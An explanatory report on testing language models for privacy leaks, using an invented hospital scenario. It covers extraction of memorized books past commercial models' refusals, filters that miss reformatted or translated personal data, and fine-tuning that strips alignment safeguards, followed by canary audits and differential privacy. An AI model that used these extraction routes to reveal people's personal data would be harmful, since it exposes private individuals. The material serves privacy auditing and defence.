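| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None, because it complied at once |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None, because it complied at once |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The last column shows that a test with too few attempts can miss memorized text. A team that stopped after 200 attempts would have reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused every time, although the model could reproduce nearly the whole book. GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many attempts and refused to continue after the first chapter. Its safeguards were clearly better at preventing this attack, but the result does not show that it had memorized less of the book.

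The researchers used different settings for each model and did not try to extract as much text as possible from each, so the table isn't a ranking. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less. All four models are now old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by late November 2025. But the method still worked on some of the systems when the researchers' 90-day disclosure period ended in December.

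These results show that a commercial model can refuse hundreds of requests for text it is able to reproduce. They don't suggest that the same models would have revealed Marlow's address, because a famous novel appears in many more places than a page from a gardening club's website and is much easier to memorize as a result.

### Filters catch only the forms they look for

One kind of filter looks for patterns, such as digits in the format of a phone number. It may miss a number that the model writes out in words or splits across two answers. Addresses are harder to catch, because "the last house on Quarry Lane" contains no number but could lead a stranger to Marlow's door. If the hospital widens the filter to catch such phrases, it may also block directions to the clinic.

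Another kind of filter compares the output with a list of protected texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have had one. In the experiments in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), it often returned an empty response with a notice naming the book it had been about to recite. This kind of filter suits bestsellers because a company can list them. To protect Marlow, the developer would need to know that his address was private and add it to the list. The developer could store a coded fingerprint instead of the address itself, but would still have to find the record first.

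Safeguards can also depend on the language of the request. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested seven open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They used English web text containing 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. They gave each model the 200 tokens before each address, handle or number, first in English and then translated into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and checked whether the model produced the correct one.

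Many of the details that leaked in English also leaked in translation. For models trained on several languages, the share was as high as 91.4% for Twitter handles, 69.2% for email addresses and 28.6% for phone numbers. The three models trained mainly on English leaked far less in translation, including at most 16.7% of the email addresses they had leaked in English.

The models might have seen the translations during training, so the researchers searched the web for 200 translated passages of each type and found no exact copies. A model can apparently learn a detail from an English page and supply it when someone writes in Italian.

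The wording still mattered. Paraphrasing the English text before giving it to the models cut the number of leaked email addresses and handles to roughly a quarter or a third, and paraphrasing it in another language cut the number to about a tenth. This helps Marlow, because a stranger probably doesn't know the exact words that came before his address.

The models in this study were small and not part of a product, so the results don't show that a commercial filter would fail. A filter that recognises phone numbers in the output should work in most languages. Training a model to refuse requests in English, or deleting a record, may give less protection in other languages. Nazare and colleagues cite research in which a fact that no longer appeared in a model's English answers usually still appeared in its Spanish or Chinese ones. A hospital whose patients speak six languages would need to test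 in all six.

### Testers without the training data cannot recognise a leak

Even when memorized text gets past the alignment training and the filters, testers may not recognise it. One of the researchers behind the ChatGPT experiment noticed on 11 July 2023 that the model sometimes behaved strangely. The team did not understand why until 31 July, when it compared the output with a public collection of training text and found long matches. In early August, several other researchers independently discovered the same behaviour but, according to Nasr and colleagues, also did not realise that the model was producing training data.

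These were specialists looking at long passages of text. A short personal detail is harder to judge, because a real email address and an invented one look alike. In the cross-language study, the larger Qwen2.5 model produced an email address in 3,114 of its answers to the Spanish prompts. Only 227 of these, about 7%, were the correct address. Some of the others may have been other people's real addresses, since the researchers compared each answer only with the expected one.

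A tester without the original records would have had 3,114 plausible addresses and no good way to pick out the 227 confirmed leaks. Assuming that the model had invented every address would miss all the leaks, while counting every address as a leak would overstate the confirmed number by a factor of about fourteen.

Testers can search the web for a suspicious detail, but this is slow and fails if the original page has gone. They can also ask the supplier to check suspected leaks against the training data, which seems reasonable for the hospital to require in its contract. Both checks help only with details that the testers find suspicious. If the hospital's assistant gave the address "14 Quarry Lane" in a sentence about gardening, a tester might well assume it was invented and not check it.

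### Fine-tuning and published parameters remove protection

A red team tests the model as it is on the day of the test. Fine-tuning it afterwards may undo some of the alignment training without removing the memorized data. This doesn't always require access to the model's parameters, because some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service. Cooper describes how Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. Rando counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, so this is solid evidence that fine-tuning can reveal text from a model's earlier training.

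Researchers disagree about how much memorized text fine-tuning can reveal. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a creative writing task and tested them on 81 copyrighted books not in the fine-tuning data. They generated 100 outputs for every passage and measured the share of each book's words that fell within a match of at least five words in any output. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4%. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami alone, the three models averaged 48.5% on books by other writers. The longest match was more than 460 words.

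Cooper, who co-wrote both the ChatGPT study and the 2026 study of book extraction, considers this score invalid. A match of five words can easily be a coincidence, and researchers normally require about 37. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a capable model could have built some matches from those words. The researchers didn't run the same test on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how often such matches occur by chance or from the summaries. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest match in that book was only 18 words.

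The paper now breaks the matches down by length, and the figures largely support Cooper's first objection. After fine-tuning on Murakami, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Those long runs would make up roughly 3% of the average book, far less than the headline figure of 48.5%. A new control compares each book with what the models wrote about unrelated books. The average score was 11.1%, so some of the overlap is ordinary English. This control doesn't address Cooper's point about the summaries, because it leaves out outputs prompted with summaries of the book being scored.

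The long matches are much stronger evidence of memorization. In GPT-4o's output, matching runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction and that fine-tuning could plausibly reveal large amounts of memorized text.

The same paper compares the base and assistant versions of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, both of which Meta publishes. The base model scored as high as 92.0%. The assistant version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, close to the level the control suggests would occur by chance, but fine-tuning raised its scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

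The drop and later recovery suggest that assistant training hid the books without removing them. But these scores use the disputed measure, and fine-tuning on novels may also have made the model better at imitating novelists, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

An attack like this also takes money and effort. Cooper estimates that generating the text for GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 a book. Someone who wanted a single address would need far fewer outputs but would also have to recognise the right answer.

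A developer that publishes a model's parameters, rather than only offering fine-tuning, can no longer watch for abuse or withdraw the service. If the hospital's supplier published the parameters of its old model two years after the hospital's test, the hospital's report would still be accurate about the assistant, but the barrier that had protected Marlow would be gone.

### Averages hide the people most exposed

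In both of the book studies, a few books leaked far more than the rest. Ahmed and colleagues extracted 10% or less of a book's text in most attempts, but they extracted almost all of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the fine-tuning study, popular books tended to score higher, and the correlation between a book's score and its number of Goodreads ratings was 0.70. This makes sense because popular books are likely to appear more often in training data.

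People differ in the same way, so an average can hide one person's risk, as it could with the hospital's 0.1% limit. Suppose a red team asks about 1,000 people ten times each and gets 30 leaks in 10,000 answers, a rate of 0.3%. The rate is the same whether the model leaked details about 30 people once each or about three people all ten times.

Testers can avoid this mistake by reporting results for each person as well as overall. Including the right people is harder. A team testing the system through the hospital's website has no list of the people in the training data, so it will tend to ask about its own members, the hospital's staff or celebrities.

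### When the behaviour of the system is what counts

There are good reasons to judge a product by what people can get out of it, whatever its parameters contain. If people can reach the model only through the hospital's assistant, and the assistant never reveals Marlow's address, the copy in the parameters does him no practical harm. A model-level test might also find passages that an attacker could obtain only after an unrealistic number of attempts. If the supplier spends its budget on removing those passages, it has less left to fix broken permissions, which can expose a patient's letters to the first person who asks.

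Evidence from ordinary prompts supports this view. Barmina and colleagues distinguish what a model can reproduce under attack from what it tends to reproduce without one. They tested three open models, traced 200,000 outputs to the training data and compared the two with a simple score:

propensity = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

Here r₁ is the amount of copying with non-adversarial prompts, and r₂ is the amount when the prompt is the true beginning of a training document. A score of 0.5 means both kinds of prompt produce the same amount. For natural sentences, the scores for near-exact copying were between 0.02 and 0.20, so attacks using the true beginning produced at least four times as much copying as non-adversarial prompts.

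Matches of at least 50 tokens were rare with everyday sentences, and many of them were Bible passages, reading exercises or repetitive loops. A patient asking about visiting hours is therefore unlikely to receive a stranger's address by accident. When the sentence was closer in subject to the training data, matches of this length appeared in 1.4% to 2.8% of outputs.

However, these were base models, and the prompts were not a sample of what real users type. The low scores also depended on the prompt. With no prompt, OLMo 3 produced far more long matches than it did under attack, which gave it a propensity of 0.82 for them. The study did not cover prompts that mention a document's topic, title or author without quoting it, such as a question about Marlow by name. Barmina and colleagues say a low score is not evidence that any particular document is safe.

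The greater difficulty is that ordinary use is only part of the risk. Someone trying to find Marlow will not send random everyday sentences. If the hospital wants to rely on the system's behaviour, it has to test against people who are looking for personal data and are willing to make many attempts.

The argument holds when users can reach the model only through the tested system. The supplier must keep the parameters secure and unpublished, and must not let customers fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its protection. The hospital must limit and monitor queries, and repeat the tests whenever the model, filters or connected data change. An internal tool that thirty clerks use to draft appointment letters could meet these conditions, but a public chatbot built on an open-weight model could not.

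The conclusion also applies only to the system the team tested. The hospital's supplier may sell the same model to hundreds of companies, some with weaker filters or none, so the supplier can't use the hospital's result to show that the model is safe everywhere. The CNIL's route for systems with strong safeguards has the same limit, because the model itself remains subject to the GDPR. The hospital may therefore have good reason to open its assistant to patients while the supplier still has to find out whether Marlow's address is in the model.

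## Testing the model directly for privacy leaks

The supplier of the hospital's model has the parameters and the training data, so it can look for Edwin Marlow's address directly. But it first has to know which record to look for, and the training data may mention millions of people. It also has no copy of the model trained without the gardening club's page, so it can't easily tell how much the page changed the model's predictions.

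Testers can avoid both problems by planting artificial records, known as canaries, in the training data. A canary audit measures how much the training process reveals about records of a certain kind, including those nobody would think to look for. It does not show whether the model contains Marlow's address.

### How a canary audit works

Suppose the hospital wants to fine-tune a model on its patients' letters so that the model can draft new ones. It could audit the result with a procedure that Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, describe:

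1. The testers write 1,000 letters about invented patients.
2. They flip a coin for each letter. If it lands heads, they add the letter to the training data, and if it lands tails, they keep it out.
3. The hospital trains the model as it normally would.
4. The testers give each of the 1,000 letters a score, such as how much more probable the model finds it than before the training.
5. They guess that the highest-scoring letters were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not. They can decline to guess about the rest.
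6. They compare their guesses with the coin flips.

The letters left out of training are a control group. They were chosen at random, so if the testers can reliably tell them apart from the letters that were included, training must have left a trace in the model. If only half of the testers' guesses are right, they have not detected a trace.

This is membership inference. A letter can leave a trace in a model even if the model can't recite it. Testers can use the same canaries to check for recitation. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) gave a model the first 50 tokens of each canary and counted how often it supplied the next ten. They then subtracted the count for canaries the model had never seen, to correct for lucky guesses.

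### What differential privacy guarantees

To turn the testers' success rate into a measure of leakage, researchers use differential privacy. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. Let M be the training method, D and D′ two sets of training data that differ by one record, and S any set of possible outcomes. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such D, D′ and S,

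P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can affect the result. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are zero, the record has no effect. The guarantee holds for every record, even against an attacker who already knows a lot about the person it describes.

Developers usually obtain the guarantee by capping how far any one record can move the parameters at each training step, then adding random noise to hide most of the record's remaining influence. More noise gives a smaller epsilon but makes it harder for the model to learn.

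An attacker's verdict that a record was in the training data is one of the outcomes that the formula covers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of included records that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of excluded records that he wrongly identifies as included. With delta ignored, the guarantee means that

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

If epsilon is 2 and the attacker accepts 1% false positives, he can identify at most about 7.4% of the people whose records were in the training data, because the limit is e² (about 7.39) times the false positive rate. He would miss most people but could still harm some of those he identified.

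With an epsilon of 8, the same calculation gives a limit far above 100%, so it rules nothing out. Such a model may still be hard to attack in practice, but its developer would need evidence other than the guarantee to show that.

### Turning guesses into a lower bound

Testers can also use the formula in reverse. If they know how well an attack worked, they can calculate the smallest epsilon that would have allowed it. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, give the bound as

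ε ≥ max { log(TPR/FPR), log((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)) }

where the logarithms are natural. Suppose the hospital's testers identify 40% of the planted letters and wrongly pick 5% of the letters that stayed out. The first term is log(0.40/0.05) = log 8, or about 2.1. The second is log(0.95/0.60), or about 0.5. The larger of the two is the bound, so the attack shows an epsilon of at least about 2.1, before allowing for sampling error and delta.

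The second term matters when an attacker is good at ruling records out. An attack with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 40% has a first term of only 0.9. But its second term is 4.1, because the attacker is nearly always right when he decides that a record was not in the training data.

Allowing for sampling error can lower the result considerably. If the rates of 40% and 5% came from 500 independent trials each, the true rates could plausibly be about 36% and 7%. A cautious tester would use those figures and report an epsilon of at least 1.6.

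This test can disprove a developer's claim but not confirm it. If the hospital's software vendor had promised an epsilon of 1, a lower bound of 1.6 would show that the promise was false, perhaps because of a coding error. If the vendor had promised 4, the same bound would be consistent with the promise, but also with a true value of 10 and a weak attack. Testers can calculate this bound for a model trained without any privacy guarantee too, and a low result is equally inconclusive.

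### Audits in one training run

Earlier audits estimated the two rates by training a model hundreds of times, with and without a single canary. Doing that with a large language model would be too expensive. Steinke and colleagues' procedure plants many canaries at once, so it needs only one training run.

They had to prove this was statistically valid, since the canaries all affect the same model. They showed that, if delta is ignored, a tester can guess each coin flip correctly with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 50% when epsilon is 0 and about 88% when it is 2. They also showed that a high total of correct guesses is no more likely than it would be if each guess were independently correct with that probability. If the hospital's testers guessed about all 1,000 letters and got more than about 900 right, they could reject a claimed epsilon of 2 with 95% confidence.

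Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier whose training guaranteed an epsilon of at most 4, and found a lower bound of 1.8. The two numbers could differ because the guarantee was too pessimistic or because the audit was too weak.

Later work suggests that weak audits explain much of the gap. The 2023 method turns each score into a yes-or-no guess, so a canary far above the cut-off counts no more than one just above it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. The scores of included and excluded canaries each follow roughly a bell curve, and the method calculates epsilon from how much the two curves differ. On an image classifier with a guaranteed epsilon of 8, it found a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with about 3.3 for the 2023 method and about 4.7 for another method published after it.

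Audits with tighter bounds catch more mistakes. Suppose a developer claims an epsilon of 4, but a coding error makes the true value 8. An audit that finds a lower bound of 6.7 would expose the error, but a lower bound of 3.3 would be consistent with the claim.

Agrawal and colleagues obtained this result by observing the noisy update to the parameters at every training step and using artificial canaries that changed the parameters as much as the training method allowed. The figure of 6.7 therefore describes what an attacker inside the training process could learn. Someone who sees only the finished model would usually learn much less, and a patient using a chat window even less.

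### Better canaries

Canaries in the same run can interfere with one another. If two of the hospital's invented letters are nearly identical and only one goes into the training data, the model may give both a high score, and the testers will wrongly guess that both were included. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called IBIS, designed to avoid this. It starts with training examples that strongly affect their own scores but hardly affect each other's, then alters them to strengthen both properties.

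They compared 1,000 IBIS canaries with other types on an image classifier trained without a privacy guarantee. With false positives limited to 5%, the testers identified these shares of the included canaries:

| Canaries | Share identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5% |
| Metagradient, an earlier method that also optimises canaries | 15% |
| Images with wrong labels | 22% |
| IBIS | 31% |

The 5% rate for ordinary images is no better than chance. Ignoring sampling error, putting these rates into the formula for epsilon would give bounds from 0 to about 1.8 for the same kind of model. A developer that wanted a flattering result could get one by planting ordinary images.

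IBIS took 1.2 hours to produce its canaries and Metagradient took 96 to 120, but the two did about equally well on models trained with differential privacy. Dagréou and colleagues also note that audits using one training run still detect less than audits that train many models.

Mitchell and colleagues at Google looked for better canaries for language models. A string of random tokens stands out, but a model with limited capacity to learn from fine-tuning may fail to memorize it. Ordinary emails are easy to learn but resemble many others. The researchers fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron.

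The researchers solved this by having a language model write emails for an imaginary energy company at a raised temperature, which makes it choose less probable words. At a temperature of 0.8 the emails read normally, while at 3 they are mostly gibberish. They planted 3,000 of these emails ten times each and kept another 3,000 out. The strangest emails worked best for membership inference, and the more readable ones worked best for testing recitation, so a team that runs both tests needs more than one kind of canary.

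The choice of canary can also determine whether a model appears safe. The researchers trained a smaller model with a tiny amount of noise, too little for a meaningful formal guarantee. The noise reduced the measured leakage, but some of the new canaries still leaked more than the researchers' threshold for concern, at which an attacker identifies 75% of included records with 25% false positives. All the older types of canary stayed below the threshold, so a developer that used only those would have concluded that this amount of noise was enough.

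Testers should prefer canaries at least as unusual as the strangest real letter, because the EDPB's test of anonymity covers every person in the training data, and patients with unusual records are most at risk. An audit with such canaries may overstate the danger to a typical patient, whose letters look like everyone else's.

Testers should plant some canaries, which are invented records, in the training data several times. A canary that appears only once will understate the risk to someone whose address appears on a dozen websites. Testers can repeat invented records freely, whereas repeating a real patient's letter would increase the danger to that patient.

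Canaries also have drawbacks. In the main Gemma experiment, they replaced 6.4% of the training data, and large numbers of the strangest ones made the model slightly worse. Testers would probably use fewer in a real product, which would make the audit less sensitive. The hospital would also have to make sure that its assistant never treated an invented patient as a real one.

### Auditing synthetic data

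Some organisations keep their model private and publish only text that it generates. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on patients' letters, have it write 100,000 artificial ones and share those with researchers. The artificial letters might seem safe because none is meant to describe a real patient.

Mitchell and colleagues tested this assumption by having the fine-tuned Gemma model generate 100,000 emails, training a second model on them, and checking whether the second model gave higher probabilities to the canaries that the first had seen. A canary may never appear in the synthetic emails but still shift their wording slightly, and the second model can accumulate thousands of these small shifts.

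An earlier audit method counted pairs of adjacent tokens in the synthetic text. With false positives limited to 1%, it identified about 1.5% of the canaries written at a temperature of 2, which is hardly better than chance. The new method identified 32.7% of them, as well as 12.3% of the real Enron emails that the researchers had used as canaries. An organisation relying on the earlier method could have wrongly concluded that the data was safe to publish.

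These canaries had each appeared ten times in the training data. The new method identified only 2.4% of the canaries that appeared three times. Canaries were also much harder to detect through the synthetic emails than through the fine-tuned model, so publishing only the synthetic text gave people some protection. The hospital would be wise to remove repeated letters before training and to audit the exact collection it plans to publish.

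### VaultGemma

In 2025, Google published VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, after applying differential privacy throughout its main training. Its developers state an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The limit of about 7.4% at 1% false positives therefore applies to this model, but only for a single sequence of 1,024 tokens.

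The developers also tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether its next 50 matched the sample. They detected no exact or near matches, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some. The test would have missed a short detail such as Marlow's address, but the mathematical guarantee covers short details too.

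The privacy protection made the model much less capable. The table compares it with Gemma 3, a similar model trained without the protection, and with GPT-2 from 2019. The first three rows are standard tests that the developers reported. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which had each model write encyclopedia articles and used a program to check their claims against Wikipedia.

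| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Claims in articles about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Overall, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, a model six years older. The last row is the most striking because VaultGemma probably trained on the science articles, which were written after GPT-2's release, yet this apparently gave it no advantage. The checking program is imperfect. In a related experiment, it often disagreed with human graders about individual claims, but the graders also found more errors in the privately trained model's text.

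A model that cannot learn much from any one record will have trouble with rare facts, whether the fact is a man's address or the side effect of an uncommon medicine. The model may make up a fact instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues measured the difficulty of learning rare facts by training GPT-2 on invented ones, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, it learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 appearances in each pass, or 900 in total. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it did not learn the fact even after 900 appearances.

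Those thresholds come from a small model and a small dataset, and differential privacy works better with larger ones. VaultGemma learned a good deal with an epsilon of 2. Still, the hospital should not expect a privately trained model to be a reliable source of medical facts. Such a model is better suited to a task like drafting letters, because the hospital wants it to learn how letters are written rather than what they say about individual patients.

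### What counts as one record

VaultGemma's guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens (very roughly 750 words), not a person or even a whole document. The developers' software split long documents across several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times. Each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

If the gardening club's page were in the data seven times, the limit for all seven copies could be as weak as an epsilon of 14. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, that limit would rule out almost nothing. The actual protection might be much better, but the developers could not guarantee it. The same problem arises if a dozen different websites mention Marlow's address.

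A hospital that trains a model on medical records must choose whether to guarantee privacy for each record or for each patient. A patient with a chronic illness may have 40 letters on file. A guarantee for each letter would protect her much less than a guarantee for each patient, which would require the developer to limit the combined influence of all 40 letters. That usually requires more noise or more data. A buyer who hears that a product has "an epsilon of 2" should therefore ask what the developer counted as one record.

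NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) describes "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting the mathematics of differential privacy into practice.

### Removing data before training

Developers can also reduce leaks with cheaper measures, most of which carry no guarantee.

Removing duplicates from the training data is the obvious first step, though it leaves paraphrased copies in place. It also makes differential privacy more useful, since the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

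**Removing personal data** deals with the problem more directly, since a model cannot memorize an address it never saw. But it is hard to find everything that identifies someone. A letter without a name may still describe the only lighthouse keeper in the county with a particular disease. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites research in which attackers used the surrounding text to reconstruct deleted details with high accuracy. Other researchers have found that medical models memorize rare patient profiles even after careful removal of identifying details.

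With **goldfish loss**, the training software skips randomly chosen tokens when it adjusts the parameters, so the model is never trained to predict the whole passage. This makes long word-for-word copying less likely. It works less well for short details, because the house number in Marlow's address may not be among the skipped tokens.

**Differential privacy** is the only one of these measures with a mathematical guarantee, but it protects only the data used in the training stage where the developer applies it. If the hospital fine-tunes its supplier's model with differential privacy, this protects the patients whose letters it used, but not Marlow, whose address was in the earlier training data. VaultGemma's developers warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

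Segal and colleagues propose a compromise for fine-tuned models that combines the predictions of two fine-tuned models with those of the original model, and lets the result differ from the original on only a few possible next tokens. In their experiments, the method resisted extraction with no visible loss of quality, and under certain assumptions they proved a limit on what an attacker can learn. But the method is applied during text generation, so someone who obtained the separate models could bypass it. Because it is designed to preserve the original model's behaviour, it would also not remove Marlow's address.

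Measures that improve privacy without making the model much worse are worth taking in almost every case. Differential privacy is easiest to justify for small, sensitive collections such as medical letters, where a leak would do the most harm. A developer that uses only the other measures has no privacy guarantee to rely on, so it needs the audit more.

### Who can run these tests

The strongest tests need access that the supplier has and the hospital usually lacks:

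| Test | Access needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for known records | The training data and the model's probabilities | The developer |
| Canary audit | The ability to add records before training, and the model's probabilities afterwards | The developer |
| Tightest audit in one run | The same, plus every update during training | The developer |
| Audit after release | Some records known to be in the training data, similar ones known to be out, and usually the model's probabilities | Some outside researchers |
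| Canaries in the document store | The ability to add documents and ask questions | The hospital |

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "accountability gap", because researchers and regulators need developers' cooperation to check the systems that pose the greatest risks. The paper proposes a way to audit a model after its release without changing its training. For example, an auditor might compare Wikipedia pages from before the model's training with pages written later.

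This is difficult because the included pages weren't chosen at random. Newer pages mention newer events, so a program could sort the two groups by date without learning anything from the model. Cebere and colleagues estimate how easily someone could distinguish the groups using only the text, and correct the audit for it. They tested the method on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned for 150 passes. Their most cautious corrected result corresponds to an attacker who identifies about 16% of included records at a 5% false positive rate. Without the correction, the figure would have been about 58%, most of which could reflect differences between the groups' text rather than leakage from the model.

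In one test, the corrected lower bound was zero. The researchers compared the Enron emails in one model's training data with emails from another collection, and the two groups were so different that a program could tell them apart almost perfectly without using the model. The audit could not have detected a leak even if there was one, so a zero from this method is not evidence of safety.

The hospital can test the parts it controls more thoroughly. Choi and colleagues developed an audit for leaks of examples that a company places in a model's input. They added a canary half the time and tried to tell from the model's answers whether it was there. The audit does not need access to the model's internals, though for some defences the researchers used an intermediate result that an ordinary user would not see. The existing defences they tested either leaked badly or made the model much less useful.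 The hospital could adapt the audit by adding invented letters to its document store and checking whether unauthorised accounts can retrieve their contents. This would test its permissions and filters, but not whether the model leaks the supplier's training data.

The hospital depends on the supplier for that. It can require a canary audit in its contract and ask for the number and type of canaries, how often each appeared, what the auditors could see and what counted as one record. An independent auditor should control the coin flips. As Cebere and colleagues point out, a company that knows which records an auditor will use can add the supposedly excluded ones to the training data, which hides the difference the audit depends on. The auditor also has to start before the supplier trains the model. A red team that the hospital hires to test the finished assistant comes too late to plant canaries.
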